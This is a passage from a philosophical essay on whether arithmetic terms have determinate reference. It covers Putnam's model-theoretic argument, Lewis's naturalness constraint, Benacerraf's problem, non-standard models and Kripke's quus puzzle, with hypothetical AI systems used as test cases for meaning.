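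Following Michael Devitt, Lewis explains why Putnam's reply can seem unanswerable. Whenever we describe a constraint on reference, a sceptic can ask how the words of our description got their reference. If we cite the same constraint, we beg the question, and if we cite a new one, the sceptic can challenge that too. The sceptic therefore can't lose the debate, but our description may still be correct, and its words may refer to definite things because of the constraint they describe.

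Lewis thinks Putnam's reply has a better motive, which is the idea that a theory of reference can be true only because we have chosen to use words in that way, since language is a human convention. But the choice would be something we say or think, so it would belong to the theory we are trying to interpret. Lewis concludes that we don't make theories of reference true by choosing them. He also asks why Putnam exempts non-natural powers of the mind, since "grasps" needs interpreting if "causes" does.

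This answers the claim that no further constraint could work, but it doesn't supply one. Lewis is confident that there is one because he finds it incredible that our words should fail to refer to definite things. We can't argue this way about Tally, because we are trying to find out whether Tally means anything definite.

Lewis's reply is most convincing for everyday words. Button and Walsh suppose that there are exactly as many cats as cherries, and that someone interprets "cat" as referring to cherries. If causal connections between cats and our use of "cat" fix what the word refers to, this interpretation is wrong, and so is any reinterpretation of "causes" that permits it. Number words have no such obvious connection to numbers, as the comparison with "Fido" showed.

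Putnam's own solution rejects the way he set up the problem. He thinks the mistake was to suppose that a language could have a complete use and still need an interpretation. He proposes that to understand a sentence is to know how to verify it, which in arithmetic means knowing what would count as a proof or a calculation. Tally's proofs and sums would then be direct evidence of understanding, because understanding would not involve a further link to one model. But then we could no longer explain what a sentence means by saying what would make it true, regardless of whether anyone could verify it. Putnam accepts this, but many people who believe in determinate arithmetic would not.

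### Swapping the numbers

Lewis points out that Putnam's argument depends little on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. An isomorphic copy of a model is enough to raise doubts about what terms refer to, and Putnam makes one in his permutation argument by rearranging the objects the model already contains.

In a language that describes only the numbers zero, one and two, we can swap the referents of "0" and "1" and adjust the other expressions to compensate.

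| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "0" | zero | one |
| "1" | one | zero |
| "2" | two | two |
| "is even" | zero, two | one, two |
| "comes before" | zero before one; zero before two; one before two | one before zero; one before two; zero before two |

"0" now names one, "1" now names zero, and "is even" now applies to one but not to zero. So "0 is even" is still true and "1 is even" is still false. "Some even number comes before every other number" is also still true, but the number that makes it true is now one instead of zero.

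*Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2005) gives the general rule, with an example in which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. We choose any rearrangement of the objects, and call the object that takes the place of x the image of x. Each name now refers to the image of its usual referent, and each predicate applies to the images of the things it usually applies to. The two changes cancel out, so simple sentences keep their truth values. Longer sentences do too, because "not" and "and" depend only on the truth of their parts, and "all" ranges over the same objects as before.

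We can rearrange all the natural numbers in the same way if we also adjust S, + and ·. A stronger logic does not prevent this, because a categorical theory allows any model that is isomorphic to the standard one. Sher's *The Logical Roots of Indeterminacy* lists four things that first-order PA leaves open: whether some statements are true, how many numbers there are, what kind of objects they are, and which object serves as which number. True arithmetic settles the truth of every statement in its language, and excluding non-standard models would settle how many numbers there are. Even together, they would not settle what kind of objects the numbers are or which object serves as which number.

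### Which sets are the numbers?

Benacerraf (1965) imagined two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. Their parents then tell them that the numbers are certain sets they already know. For Ernie, the successor of x is the set consisting of x and all the members of x, as quoted in Rössler's *Retour sur Benacerraf* (2014). For Johnny, it is the set whose only member is x. If both start with the empty set as 0, they get the following numbers.

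| Number | Ernie's set | Johnny's set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no members | no members |
| 1 | {0} | {0} |
| 2 | {0, 1} | {1} |
| 3 | {0, 1, 2} | {2} |

Benacerraf imagines two children, Ernie and Johnny, who agree about every sum and every theorem of arithmetic and count apples equally well. But Ernie believes that 3 has three members, including 1, while Johnny believes that its only member is 2. Nothing in arithmetic could show that either child is right. Benacerraf concludes that numbers are not sets, and then argues that they are not objects at all.

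Structuralists hold that arithmetic describes a structure, and that a number's relations to the other numbers are all that matter about it. On this view, Ernie and Johnny do not disagree about arithmetic, because the two collections of sets they have found both have the structure it describes.

One of Sher's examples suggests why this failure of reference may be harmless. Take a model whose only objects are Bill Clinton and George Bush, and replace them with the numbers 1 and 2. The phrase "exactly one" now applies to different collections, but it still means what it should, because its meaning doesn't depend on whether the objects are politicians or numbers. But the word "president" now applies to the numbers 1 and 2, which is clearly wrong. Structuralists treat "27" as more like "exactly one" than "president". If the meaning of "27" depends only on its place in the series, an interpretation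 that changes the objects but keeps the series still captures everything a speaker intended.

Button and Walsh describe a stronger view, held by the structuralist Stewart Shapiro, that the number structure exists in its own right and consists of places, so that "27" refers to the place for 27. They object that places are abstract objects too, so we can still ask why "27" should refer to that place instead of to some other abstract object. A structuralist can instead accept that "27" picks out no particular object. But the structuralist's reply to Benacerraf doesn't extend to M, because M has a different structure.

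### Favouring natural interpretations

Lewis suggests a further constraint, which he credits to G. H. Merrill: some things are better suited than others to be what words stand for. Most collections of things are arbitrary, such as one containing a teacup, a sparrow and a left shoe, but a few correspond to real similarities and differences in the world. Lewis calls these more natural, and he proposes that the correct interpretation best balances making the claims we accept true with giving our words natural meanings.

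Lewis considers the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, the most natural. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* states that he measures the naturalness of other properties by the length of their shortest definition in terms of these. Being a cat has a very long definition, but most arbitrary collections would have far longer ones.

Williams argues that we have reason to count simplicity when choosing an interpretation, apart from the need to answer Putnam. Lewis held that the laws of nature are the axioms of the best theory of the world, where a good theory is simple as well as accurate. If the facts about meaning are likewise given by the best theory of how people use sentences, simplicity should count there too.

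The proposal works well against swapped interpretations. If we exchange zero and one among the natural numbers, "is even" comes to mean "is even and not zero, or is one". This definition is longer because it starts with the old meaning and adds to it. Williams also grants that addition is more natural than a function such as quus. But he points out that Lewis has no proof that every bad interpretation is more complicated. Another description of the swapped meaning might be just as short.

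If we apply the measure to Ernie and Johnny, we might have to conclude that "3" refers to the set whose only member is 2, because Johnny's rule for forming the next number is simpler than Ernie's. The simplicity of the rule seems a poor reason to believe this. A structuralist can avoid the conclusion by using naturalness only to choose between structures, not between collections with the same structure.

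### Is the standard model more natural?

It is unclear how to measure the naturalness of M. Numbers have no mass or charge, so we can't define them from physical properties alone and have to count some mathematical vocabulary as natural from the start. If we choose "ordinary number", the standard model counts as the most natural, but only because we have assumed the answer.

If we begin with sets, Dedekind's definition of the ordinary numbers is short. Skolem's construction of a non-standard model starts from the ordinary numbers and needs considerably more. But as with the swapped interpretations, this doesn't show that the shortest possible description of a non-standard model is longer.

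M is much more complicated than the standard model, though showing this assumes that the vocabulary of arithmetic has its ordinary meaning. The formula "x + y = z" describes the standard model's addition, but no formula of arithmetic describes M's, even if we use ordinary numbers as labels for its elements. This is because there is no upper limit to the complexity of the sets that M's elements encode, which is also the reason behind Pakhomov's result about true arithmetic.

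If Lewis's constraint is real, it need not matter that Thoralf could reinterpret the words we use to describe it. Tally's sentences and the greater naturalness of the standard model would together give Tally's words their ordinary meaning, and an observer who knew this could conclude that Tally means the ordinary numbers. This argument assumes that mathematical structures differ objectively in naturalness and that these differences affect what words mean. Tally's behaviour can't establish either assumption.

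Ledger is a harder case for the proposal. The standard interpretation is more natural but makes Ledger's axiom "PA is inconsistent" false, while everything Ledger accepts can be true under a non-standard interpretation. Lewis says that the balance between truth and naturalness is vague, so we can't tell from his account whether one false axiom and its consequences are enough to justify the less natural interpretation.

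### When the simplest interpretation is absurd

Williams argues that Lewis's measure can favour a clearly wrong interpretation. He considers a community whose everyday beliefs are consistent with there being only finitely many things. For some number n, these beliefs have a model with exactly n objects, and we can let the objects be the numbers below n. "Billy" might then refer to 12, and "is human" might apply to a long list of numbers. The lists are finite, so we can write down this interpretation using a fixed number of logical connectives, which Williams calls m.

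He then compares this with the intended interpretation, on which "is human" applies to humans. Lewis's measure requires us to define "human" in terms of fundamental physics. A world could be exactly like ours down to its quarks, except that the quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of smaller particles still. Each additional layer makes the definition of "human" longer, but it doesn't change what people say or the length of the numerical interpretation. With enough layers, the intended interpretation needs more than m connectives, which makes it longer than the numerical one. People in that world would speak and behave exactly as we do, but on Lewis's account, the better interpretation would be the one on which their names for one another refer to numbers.

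Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean, and adds that we can't be sure ours isn't one of them. We could block the argument by counting properties such as being human as fundamentally natural too, however many layers lie beneath them. But he thinks this is a large metaphysical commitment to make for the sake of a theory of meaning.

As Williams presents it, the argument does not cover a community that accepts PA, because PA has no finite models. But it seems possible to extend the argument, since it needs only an interpretation that we can describe in finitely many words, whatever the world is like at the smallest scale. If a procedure can list everything a community accepts, and the list is consistent, logicians can construct a model of the list out of numbers and describe the model with a formula of arithmetic. The formula also determines which sentences are true in the model.

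The number words in this model can't have their standard interpretation, because the formula would then define truth for all of arithmetic within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. So in a world with enough layers, the intended interpretation of the community's whole language would rank lower on Lewis's measure than one on which its number words cover non-standard elements. A third interpretation might rank above both, such as one that keeps the ordinary meaning of the number words and reinterprets only the rest. But Lewis's measure does not guarantee that an interpretation using the ordinary numbers will rank highest, even if those numbers are more natural on their own than any non-standard model.

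### Making the speaker reasonable

Donald Davidson proposed that we should interpret people so that they come out largely right and reasonable, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* traces Lewis's work on the subject to a 1974 paper that began as a response to Davidson. If charity is part of what makes an interpretation correct, and not just useful advice for an interpreter, it might be the further fact we need. The right interpretation would then be the one on which the speaker is most rational, with mostly true beliefs, good reasons for them, and actions that make sense given those beliefs.

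Truth can't distinguish the standard model from M, because every sentence Tally accepts is true in both. The quality of Tally's proofs can't distinguish them either, since a valid proof is valid on either interpretation.

Lewis's convention-based version doesn't help either. As Williams describes it, it first matches a sentence with a proposition when there is a convention of uttering the sentence only if one believes the proposition. Lewis counts propositions as the same if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. Truths of arithmetic presumably hold in all possible circumstances, so "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" express the same proposition, and they would express it on the non-standard interpretation too.

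Actions can sometimes distinguish between models in which a sentence has different truth values. Suppose Ledger could bet money on whether the program searching for a contradiction in PA will halt. Betting heavily that it will halt makes sense if Ledger means the ordinary numbers and is mistaken about them. If Ledger means a non-standard model, "the program halts" allows for halting after a non-standard number of steps, in which case the bet would never pay out. So if Ledger insisted that the program halts but refused every bet, we would have some reason to prefer a non-standard interpretation. But the same sentences of arithmetic are true in M as in the standard model, so Tally has the same reasons for every bet whichever of them it means.

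Charity might still favour the standard model when Tally generalises from examples. Suppose Tally checks the even numbers from 4 to a billion, finds that each is the sum of two primes, and becomes fairly confident that all larger even numbers are too. If Tally means the ordinary numbers, it has generalised from some of them to the rest. If it means the elements of M, its conclusion also covers c, which is larger than any number it could check. The second generalisation seems to go further beyond the examples, and so to be less reasonable.

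However, in M the general claim is true of every element if and only if it is true of every ordinary number, so the inference is equally reliable on both interpretations. It is less reasonable on the non-standard one only if Tally would need a separate reason to expect c to behave like the numbers it has checked. But most ordinary numbers are also far too large for anyone to check or even write down, and we usually think it reasonable to generalise to them. To treat c differently, we need a standard that groups the ordinary numbers together and excludes c. A difference in naturalness would supply one, but then charity depends on Lewis's constraint and can't replace it.

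## Can the doubt be stated by someone who does not already understand the numbers?

So far we have let the sceptic Thoralf describe non-standard models and looked for a way to rule them out. Several philosophers reply that Thoralf cannot coherently state his doubt, because anyone who can describe a non-standard model already understands the ordinary numbers.

### What it takes to describe a non-standard model

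Thoralf's doubt starts from facts about first-order sentences, which are finite strings of symbols. Their finite length matters because infinitely long sentences could rule out the non-standard models. Proofs have to be finite too, and the compactness argument relied on this. Even "true in a model" depends on the notion of finiteness, because logicians define it first for the simplest sentences and then, step by step, for longer ones. Button and Walsh, who take the point from Timothy Bays, say that a sceptic who uses model theory to argue that the numbers are not unique up to isomorphism undermines the theory her own argument depends on.

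Using simpler symbols doesn't avoid the problem. Charles Parsons took strings of strokes, such as ||||, to be the objects of mathematical intuition. But he held that the concept of such a string "involves iteration", as van Atten (2015) reports in *Intuition, iteration, induction*. A string is what we get by adding one stroke after another and stopping after finitely many strokes.

Michael Dummett argued in the 1960s that any framework in which we can describe models of arithmetic already involves the notion of a natural number, or a stronger notion such as a set. He concluded that we can't use models to explain what it is to know the meaning of "natural number". This counts against some of Thoralf's opponents as well as against Thoralf.

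Another argument concerns the suggestion that we ourselves might mean a non-standard model. Button and Walsh find this argument in several writers who took the idea from Putnam. He argued that someone who had always been a brain in a vat could not truly say so, because that person's word "vat" would not refer to vats. Suppose Thoralf tells us that some of our numbers, such as c, have infinitely many numbers before them. If our words had a non-standard interpretation, c would count as finite, so "infinitely many" would not apply to the numbers before it. Thoralf's suggestion would still be false as we understand the words.

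### The sceptic's best reply

Button and Smith think that the simplest form of Thoralf's doubt is confused. Thoralf asks us to treat all mathematical language as if it still needed an interpretation, but he uses model theory, which is itself mathematics, as if it already had one.

They also offer Thoralf a better version of his argument, as a reductio, which derives something unacceptable from an opponent's beliefs and doesn't require the person making it to share them. His opponent is a realist, who believes that model theory is true and that our number words refer to one structure. By the realist's own standards, PA has many models of different forms. If the realist can't explain how we refer to one of them and not another, Thoralf can object without claiming to understand model theory himself.

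Button and Smith accept that this challenge is coherent, but think it has become very general. Thoralf is probably confident that the realist has no answer because numbers have no physical connection with us. If so, he is asking how people refer to anything abstract, and non-standard models have little to do with that question. But a more specific challenge remains. Structuralists who deny that "27" picks out one object don't have to explain how it does so, but they still have to explain why our arithmetic is about a structure without c.

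At most, the reductio shows that the realist's beliefs are inconsistent. The realist could still hold that our number words have a definite meaning and give up another belief, such as the belief that reference always has an explanation.

The realist's argument is limited too. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't explain how we came to understand "finite". It resembles a transcendental argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* describes as starting from something the opponent can't question, such as having a certain ability, and showing that it requires the very thing the opponent doubts. Here the ability is stating the doubt, which requires understanding "finite". In the same way, someone who asks in fluent English whether they understand any English shows that they do, but not how they learned it.

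### Why the argument does not carry over to Tally

The argument rules out the doubt only for the person who makes it. We can say "Tally means a non-standard model" without undermining ourselves, because we describe the model in our own words and make a claim about Tally's. The claim may be false, but not because we understand it. We have already taken the corresponding claim about Ledger seriously.

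Even if Tally made the argument, that wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose we teach it set theory and model theory, and it concludes that its numbers are the standard ones. But we saw that Tally might have learned "standard" as a word that also covers c. Its conclusion would then be true in its sense of the word, even if its numbers include c.

Mathematical examples of this appear in Hamkins and Yang's *Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013), which studies models of arithmetic that serve as "the standard model" inside some model of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. A countable non-standard model can play this role if it satisfies every sentence of arithmetic that ZFC proves about the natural numbers and is computably saturated. Computable saturation means, roughly, that if a procedure can list some conditions, and each finite selection of them is met by some element, then a single element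 meets them all. Inside the model of ZFC, the sentence "these are the standard numbers" is true of such a structure, although the structure contains elements like c.

Button and Walsh describe a similar worry about other people. If Kurt answers the sceptic by relying on his own language, he may be sure of his own numbers and still not know whether Michael shares them. Parsons's matching proof addresses this worry, with the limits discussed earlier.

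If we could explain why our own number words refer to the ordinary numbers, we could check whether the same explanation applies to Tally. We may be able to conclude from the self-undermining argument that our words do refer to them, but we can't learn from it what to look for in another system.

### Models that share their numbers but not their truths

Some people accept that arithmetic is indeterminate. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets and extends this pluralism to arithmetic, so there may be no single intended model of arithmetic. He thinks it is circular to use Dedekind's theorem against this view, because the theorem explains the numbers by appealing to arbitrary sets of numbers, which we have even less reason to think are definite.

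Hamkins and Yang proved that if ZFC is consistent, it has two models with the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication, but in which a certain sentence of arithmetic is true of those numbers in one model and false in the other. They note that logicians have long known the methods behind the proof, which runs as follows.

1. We start with a countable model of set theory, M₁, whose natural numbers N are non-standard. M₁ contains a set T of all the sentences that count in M₁ as true of N. Sentences have codes, so we can treat T as a set of elements of N. It includes "sentences" of non-standard length.
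2. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines T. So for any finite list of formulas, there is a sentence in T and another outside T that satisfy exactly the same formulas on the list. Otherwise, we could use the list to define T.
3. N and T together are computably saturated. There is therefore a single pair, σ in T and τ outside it, that no formula of arithmetic distinguishes.
4. It follows that we can match N with itself in a way that preserves addition and multiplication and takes τ to σ.
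5. Let M₂ be a copy of M₁ in which we have replaced each number with the one matched to it. M₂ has the same numbers, sums and products as M₁. But σ now has the place that τ had, so σ is false in M₂ and true in M₁.

The two models agree about every sentence of ordinary length. They can disagree about σ only because it has non-standard length, so nobody could write it down.

By the same method, two models can have the same numbers, order and addition, while a · b = d is true in one and false in the other for some particular a, b and d. Both a and b must be non-standard, because multiplying by an ordinary number is repeated addition.

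Hamkins and Yang use the theorem against an inference they find in the logician Solomon Feferman, who wrote that our conception of the natural numbers is completely clear, "and thence" that all statements of arithmetic are definite. They reply that the structure could be definite even if the truths about it were not. In their view, the claim that these truths are definite is about a further object, the set of all true sentences, and needs its own defence.

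An obvious objection is that Hamkins and Yang's examples all involve non-standard numbers. They answer that this begs the question, because it assumes that "standard" is definite. They agree that the truths would be definite if the numbers we use to measure the length of sentences were the same as the numbers the sentences are about, but they want an account of how we know the two are the same. Roman Kossak objected that σ changes its meaning between the models, since in M₂ it plays the part that τ played in M₁. Hamkins and Yang reply that σ has the same symbols in the same arrangement in both models. They also report an example by Jim Schmerl in which no such exchange of roles explains the disagreement.

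Someone might also try to prove by induction that arithmetical truth is definite. The argument would be that the simplest sentences have definite truth values, and that if sentences at one level of complexity do, so do sentences at the next. Hamkins and Yang doubt that "definite" is a suitable property for induction, but they say such a proof is the kind of further argument they are asking for.

The theorem leaves a gap in one argument for determinacy, but it doesn't show that arithmetic is indeterminate. Its proof uses ordinary set theory, and the result is compatible with there being one standard model, in which every sentence of ordinary length is true or false.

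### What a finite mind could settle

Warren and Waxman (2016), in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, give a more direct argument for indeterminacy. They call a sentence determinately true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, meaning every one compatible with what our words mean. They argue that if arithmetic is determinate, something must explain why. They don't infer indeterminacy merely because some axioms leave a sentence open.

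They place two constraints on the explanation. First, abstract objects can't play an essential part in it. A laptop with a mass of one kilogram presses on a desk with a force of 9.81 newtons, but the number 9.81 doesn't make anything happen, and in other units we would use a different number. Second, humans have no powers of thought beyond what a computer could in principle reproduce.

Warren and Waxman then argue that determinacy would have to come from the world or from our practice. The first constraint seems to rule out the world, since nothing about the numbers themselves makes our words refer to them. If our practice is computable, a procedure could list the sentences of the arithmetical theory it contains. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent theory of this kind settles every arithmetical sentence. Adding axioms would settle some more sentences, but the same argument would apply to the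 larger theory.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from what our practice lets us prove to what our words mean. A computable practice might pick out a structure without enabling anyone to list all the truths about it. Halbach and Horsten, for example, argue that our way of adding picks out the standard model. Warren and Waxman consider several such proposals, including open-ended induction, the ω-rule and Field's appeal to time, and doubt that any of them works. But they answer "Maybe" when they ask whether their own argument is sound, and they don't claim to have refuted every proposal.

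*Arithmetic is Determinate* (Goodsell 2021) defends the usual view by proving determinacy in a logic that includes possibility and plural expressions such as "some things". Someone who doubts that "all sets" has a definite meaning could raise the same doubt about "some things".

Warren and Waxman's argument applies to people and machines alike. Tally is a program, so its practice is certainly computable. If this alone made its number words indeterminate, ours would be too, assuming human thought is also computable. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose reject that assumption, and in effect argue from the determinacy of arithmetic to the conclusion that human thought is not computable. Warren and Waxman find the determinacy of arithmetic much less certain than the scientific picture of the mind that Lucas and Penrose would have us give up.

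### What happens to "provable" and "consistent"

If arithmetic were indeterminate, some claims about proofs would be too. We saw that if PA were the only constraint on our words, it would be indeterminate whether PA is consistent. The same holds for any richer theory whose axioms a program can list, if our practice settles only what follows from the theory and the theory proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency. It would then be indeterminate whether 0 = 1 is provable in that theory, although this looks like a plain question about strings of symbols.

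This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace truth with proof. Landsman and Singh (2025), in *Is mathematics like a game?*, deny that sentences of arithmetic are true or false independently of any axioms. They hold instead that it can be true that a sentence is a theorem of a particular formal system, much as it can be true that someone has played a game correctly. This works well when we have a proof whose steps we can check. But "there is no proof of 0 = 1" covers proofs of every finite length. This difficulty doesn't arise for chess, because there are only finitely many games and we could in principle go through them all.

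Even the set of sentences that count as axioms can vary between models. Hamkins and Yang discuss a theorem that every model of ZFC contains an object that is itself a model of ZFC. This holds even if "ZFC is inconsistent" is true in the larger model. Such a larger model has non-standard numbers, and its version of ZFC includes extra "axioms" of non-standard length. The object satisfies all the real axioms but fails some of the extra ones, so it doesn't count as a model of ZFC inside the larger model. The same can happen with PA, which has an induction axiom for every formula.

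Someone who accepts these consequences can still state the view. We can use a vague word such as "bald" to say things that are true wherever we draw the line, such as that a man with less hair than a bald man is also bald. Similarly, the compactness theorem could be determinately true even if "finite" were indeterminate, because its ordinary proof works on every admissible interpretation. So we could assert that PA has models of different forms without having a definite notion of finiteness. This weakens the charge that the sceptic's doubt defeats itself. But "our numbers are the standard ones" would be determinately true for the same reason, so the sceptic's complaint would have to be that the meaning of "standard" isn't definite enough to settle every question, not that we fail to mean the standard model.

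On this view, some of our claims about Ledger might be indeterminate, such as the claim that its theory is consistent. But the sums and proofs a system has actually written down are particular finite strings, and their contents are determinate on all the views discussed here.

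## Does a finite record of correct sums show that a system means addition?

Suppose that a system called Tally has answered thousands of sums correctly, all with numbers below 57. We now ask for 68 + 57, and it answers 125. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 but says that an answer like this may still be a mistake. By "plus", Tally may have meant quus, a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Quus fits all the earlier answers, but if Tally meant quus, it should have answered 5 this time. We can't simply reply that the new answer rules out quus, because the sceptic can treat it as a slip.

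Kripke's own example was a person. The number 57 is arbitrary, since there is always some number larger than any that a given person has added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that we may assume we know everything the speaker has ever done or thought. The sceptic asks which of these facts makes it true that "plus" meant addition, and concludes that if we can't find one even then, there is none, so the meaning of "plus" would be indeterminate and not just underdetermined by the evidence.

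The sceptic can also reinterpret any rule we say the speaker learned. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's example of a rule for adding two numbers: count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic replies that the speaker has used "count" only finitely often too, so by "count" the speaker could have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the combined heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. If we explain "count" by another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that one as well. The sceptic can do the same with any written instructions among Tally's training examples.

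### What Tally would have answered

The natural reply is that even before anyone asked, Tally would have answered 125 if asked. Philosophers call a tendency of this kind a disposition. A glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. On the dispositional account of meaning, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked for one. Kripke objected that our dispositions are finite, include dispositions to make mistakes, and don't establish what a speaker ought to answer.

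Some numerals are so long that a person would die before reading to the end, so nobody is disposed to add them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus to agree with addition on every pair of numbers the speaker could add, and to give 5 for the rest. The limit is easier to locate for a language model like Tally, which can take in only a certain amount of text at a time. If two numerals don't fit, Tally isn't disposed to add them.

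Simon Blackburn replied that a speaker can have dispositions that cover numbers too large for him or her to add in practice. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near another star, although it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, he argued, we can ask what a speaker would answer by repeating the steps he or she already uses. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass would still be the same sort of thing near another star, but a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone with a brain that size would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and this doesn't show that the rest of us have the potential to win the world championship. Kripke thought that we have no idea what a person with an enlarged brain would do, since he or she might go mad or start giving answers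 that fit quus.

The objection about mistakes arises with small numbers. Suppose someone regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We would normally say she means addition and gets the sum wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, her "plus" must stand for a function for which 28 is the correct answer.

Jared Warren's remedy is to consider only normal conditions, in which the speaker is rested, sober and so on, and to require that she almost certainly give the sum in those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a speaker who meant some other function, and kept getting it wrong, could meet the same requirement. To exclude such a case, we would have to say that in normal conditions the speaker means addition, which is what we wanted to explain. For Tally, we might call conditions normal when the numerals are no longer than those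 in its training, but if we choose this range because Tally's answers within it are correct, we have already assumed that it means addition.

Kripke thought the objection about what a speaker ought to answer was the most important. If Tally means addition, then it should answer 125, whatever it will actually say. We can use a description of its dispositions to predict its answer, but not to judge whether that answer is correct. Philosophers disagree about how much this adds to the other objections. Some think meaning something by a word puts a speaker under an obligation, and that no fact about dispositions could explain an obligation. Others think meaning something by a word only makes some answers correct and others incorrect. On that view, a dispositional account that could deal with mistakes and very long numerals might have nothing left to explain.

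### Judging an answer by everything else a speaker does

Kripke's version of the dispositional account is based only on how a speaker answers sums. Jackman argues in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that this is too narrow. He thinks the meaning of a word depends on all of a speaker's uses of it, the sentences she accepts and the corrections she would make. The right interpretation is the one that best fits all of these together, so any single use can be wrong if it conflicts with enough of the rest. For example, someone might call a distant raccoon a cat in poor light. If she would call it a raccoon from closer up, and believes that cats don't turn into raccoons as we approach them, she was wrong by her own standards.

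We can treat the forgotten carry in the same way. If the speaker counts out 19 marbles and another 19, gets 38, and then withdraws her answer of 28, then 28 was a mistake. And if she is disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57", the sceptic has to find more settled habits of hers that conflict with that answer. Jackman doubts that we have any such habits. Even if the sceptic did find some, they would show that we had meant quus, so there would still be a fact about what we meant.

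Jackman concedes that the finiteness of our dispositions is a more serious problem, but he thinks we have more relevant dispositions than Kripke allows. To add 1 to a numeral that ends in 7, we change the 7 to an 8 without reading the digits before it, however many there are. If someone shows us two enormous numerals and says they add up to 5, we reject the claim without working out the sum. We also accept the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y) for any numerals we see, without checking their length. These dispositions don't exclude every rival to addition. For instance, a function could differ from addition by a single digit when both numbers are too long to read. Jackman calls his reply only a start.

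He also thinks the remaining indeterminacy would be less shocking than the original puzzle. We know exactly what quus is and feel sure we don't mean it, but nobody can write down a sum on which addition and one of these remaining functions disagree. Most of us already accept that "red" has no precise boundary, though we expect "plus" to be more definite.

If Jackman is right, a list of sums is only part of the evidence we need about Tally. We could also ask it for the last digit of a very long sum, or whether two numbers of a thousand digits each could add up to 5. We could show it one of its wrong answers beside the right one and see which it keeps. We would get little of this evidence from a network trained only to complete sums, so its mistakes might be much harder to identify.

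### Agreement with other people

Kripke, in an answer he attributed to Wittgenstein, accepted that no fact about a speaker makes "plus" mean addition. He suggested asking instead when we are entitled to say that someone means addition, and why saying so is useful. We are entitled to say it if the person's answers agree with ours in enough cases, especially simple ones, and any wrong answers look like failed attempts at our procedure rather than bizarre responses. Saying so is useful because it tells us whom we can rely on. For example, a customer who asks a grocer for five apples needs the grocer to go on from "four" in the usual way. A person who had always lived alone could not be right or wrong in this sense, because there would be nobody else's answers to compare with theirs.

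Blackburn objected that a community has no advantage over an individual here. A community's dispositions are also finite, so they too fit both addition and some function that differs from it at very large numbers. If whatever seems right to a solitary speaker is right, the same is true of whatever seems right to the community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty with Kripke's answer, which gives a rule for saying that people mean addition. If there are no facts about which rule anyone follows, there is no fact about whether we are following that one.

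We could often say that Tally means addition by Kripke's standard, since its answers agree with ours. But the standard also covers how a speaker goes wrong, so we would need to see Tally's mistakes. Barman and colleagues add that other people can go on correcting a speaker indefinitely, while a network under test faces only a fixed list of questions and approved answers. Fenoglio (2026) goes further in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that only the people who read a language model's output hold it to any standard. He thinks no improvement in performance could change this, because being answerable to others is a position within a practice, not an ability we could test for. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

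### What makes a machine an adder

Kripke argued that the sceptic's challenge also applies to a calculator, even though its construction appears to settle what it will display for any sum. If "the machine" means its program, the sceptic can reinterpret the program's instructions like any others. If it means the physical device, the device can hold only so many digits and will eventually break down.

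When a gear slips and the display shows the wrong numeral, we say that the calculator has malfunctioned because we know what its designer wanted it to do. A designer who wanted a different function might have built an identical device and relied on the gear to slip. So we can't tell from the physical facts alone which displays are results and which are faults.

We can settle whether an ordinary calculator means addition by asking its designer, though the sceptic will then ask what the designer meant by "addition". Tally is a harder case because nobody wrote a definition of addition into it. Its developers presumably wanted it to add, but they conveyed this through finitely many examples, and training may have produced something else.

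In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Ross (1992) used Kripke's example to argue that no machine adds. Any machine's outputs also fit a function that differs from addition in cases the machine never reaches. Ross's example is a function that gives the sum for 10⁴⁰ years and one more than the sum after that, by which time the universe may have ended. More outputs don't help, even infinitely many, since two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on some odd ones. Kripke's sceptic infers that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross instead concludes that the machine only simulates addition, much as a puppet simulates walking, because adding excludes every rival function and the machine's operations exclude none of them.

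Ross holds, however, that people really do add. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22. If our thinking had no such definite form, he argues, none of our reasoning would be valid and arguing for anything would be pointless. Feser (2017) summarises the argument in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*: all formal thinking is determinate, no physical process is determinate, and so no formal thinking is a physical process.

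An objection to this argument comes from Boghossian's point that the sceptic's reasoning has no premise about what sort of thing has the meaning, so it applies to an immaterial mind as much as to a brain or a calculator. An immaterial mind has also considered only finitely many sums. Kripke examined mental images, inner experiences and a special mental state of meaning addition, and his sceptic rejected them all. Ross needs the whole function to be present in a single act of adding, and he says that it is, but he does not explain how a thought could achieve this.

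Ross also seems to apply different standards to people and machines. He dismisses our inability to add very long numbers as accidental to what we are doing. If that is reasonable, it is unclear why limited memory and a limited lifetime should count against a machine. He answers that a machine can't do everything it does and also everything it might have done. But a physical thing can have a disposition without displaying it in every possible case, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

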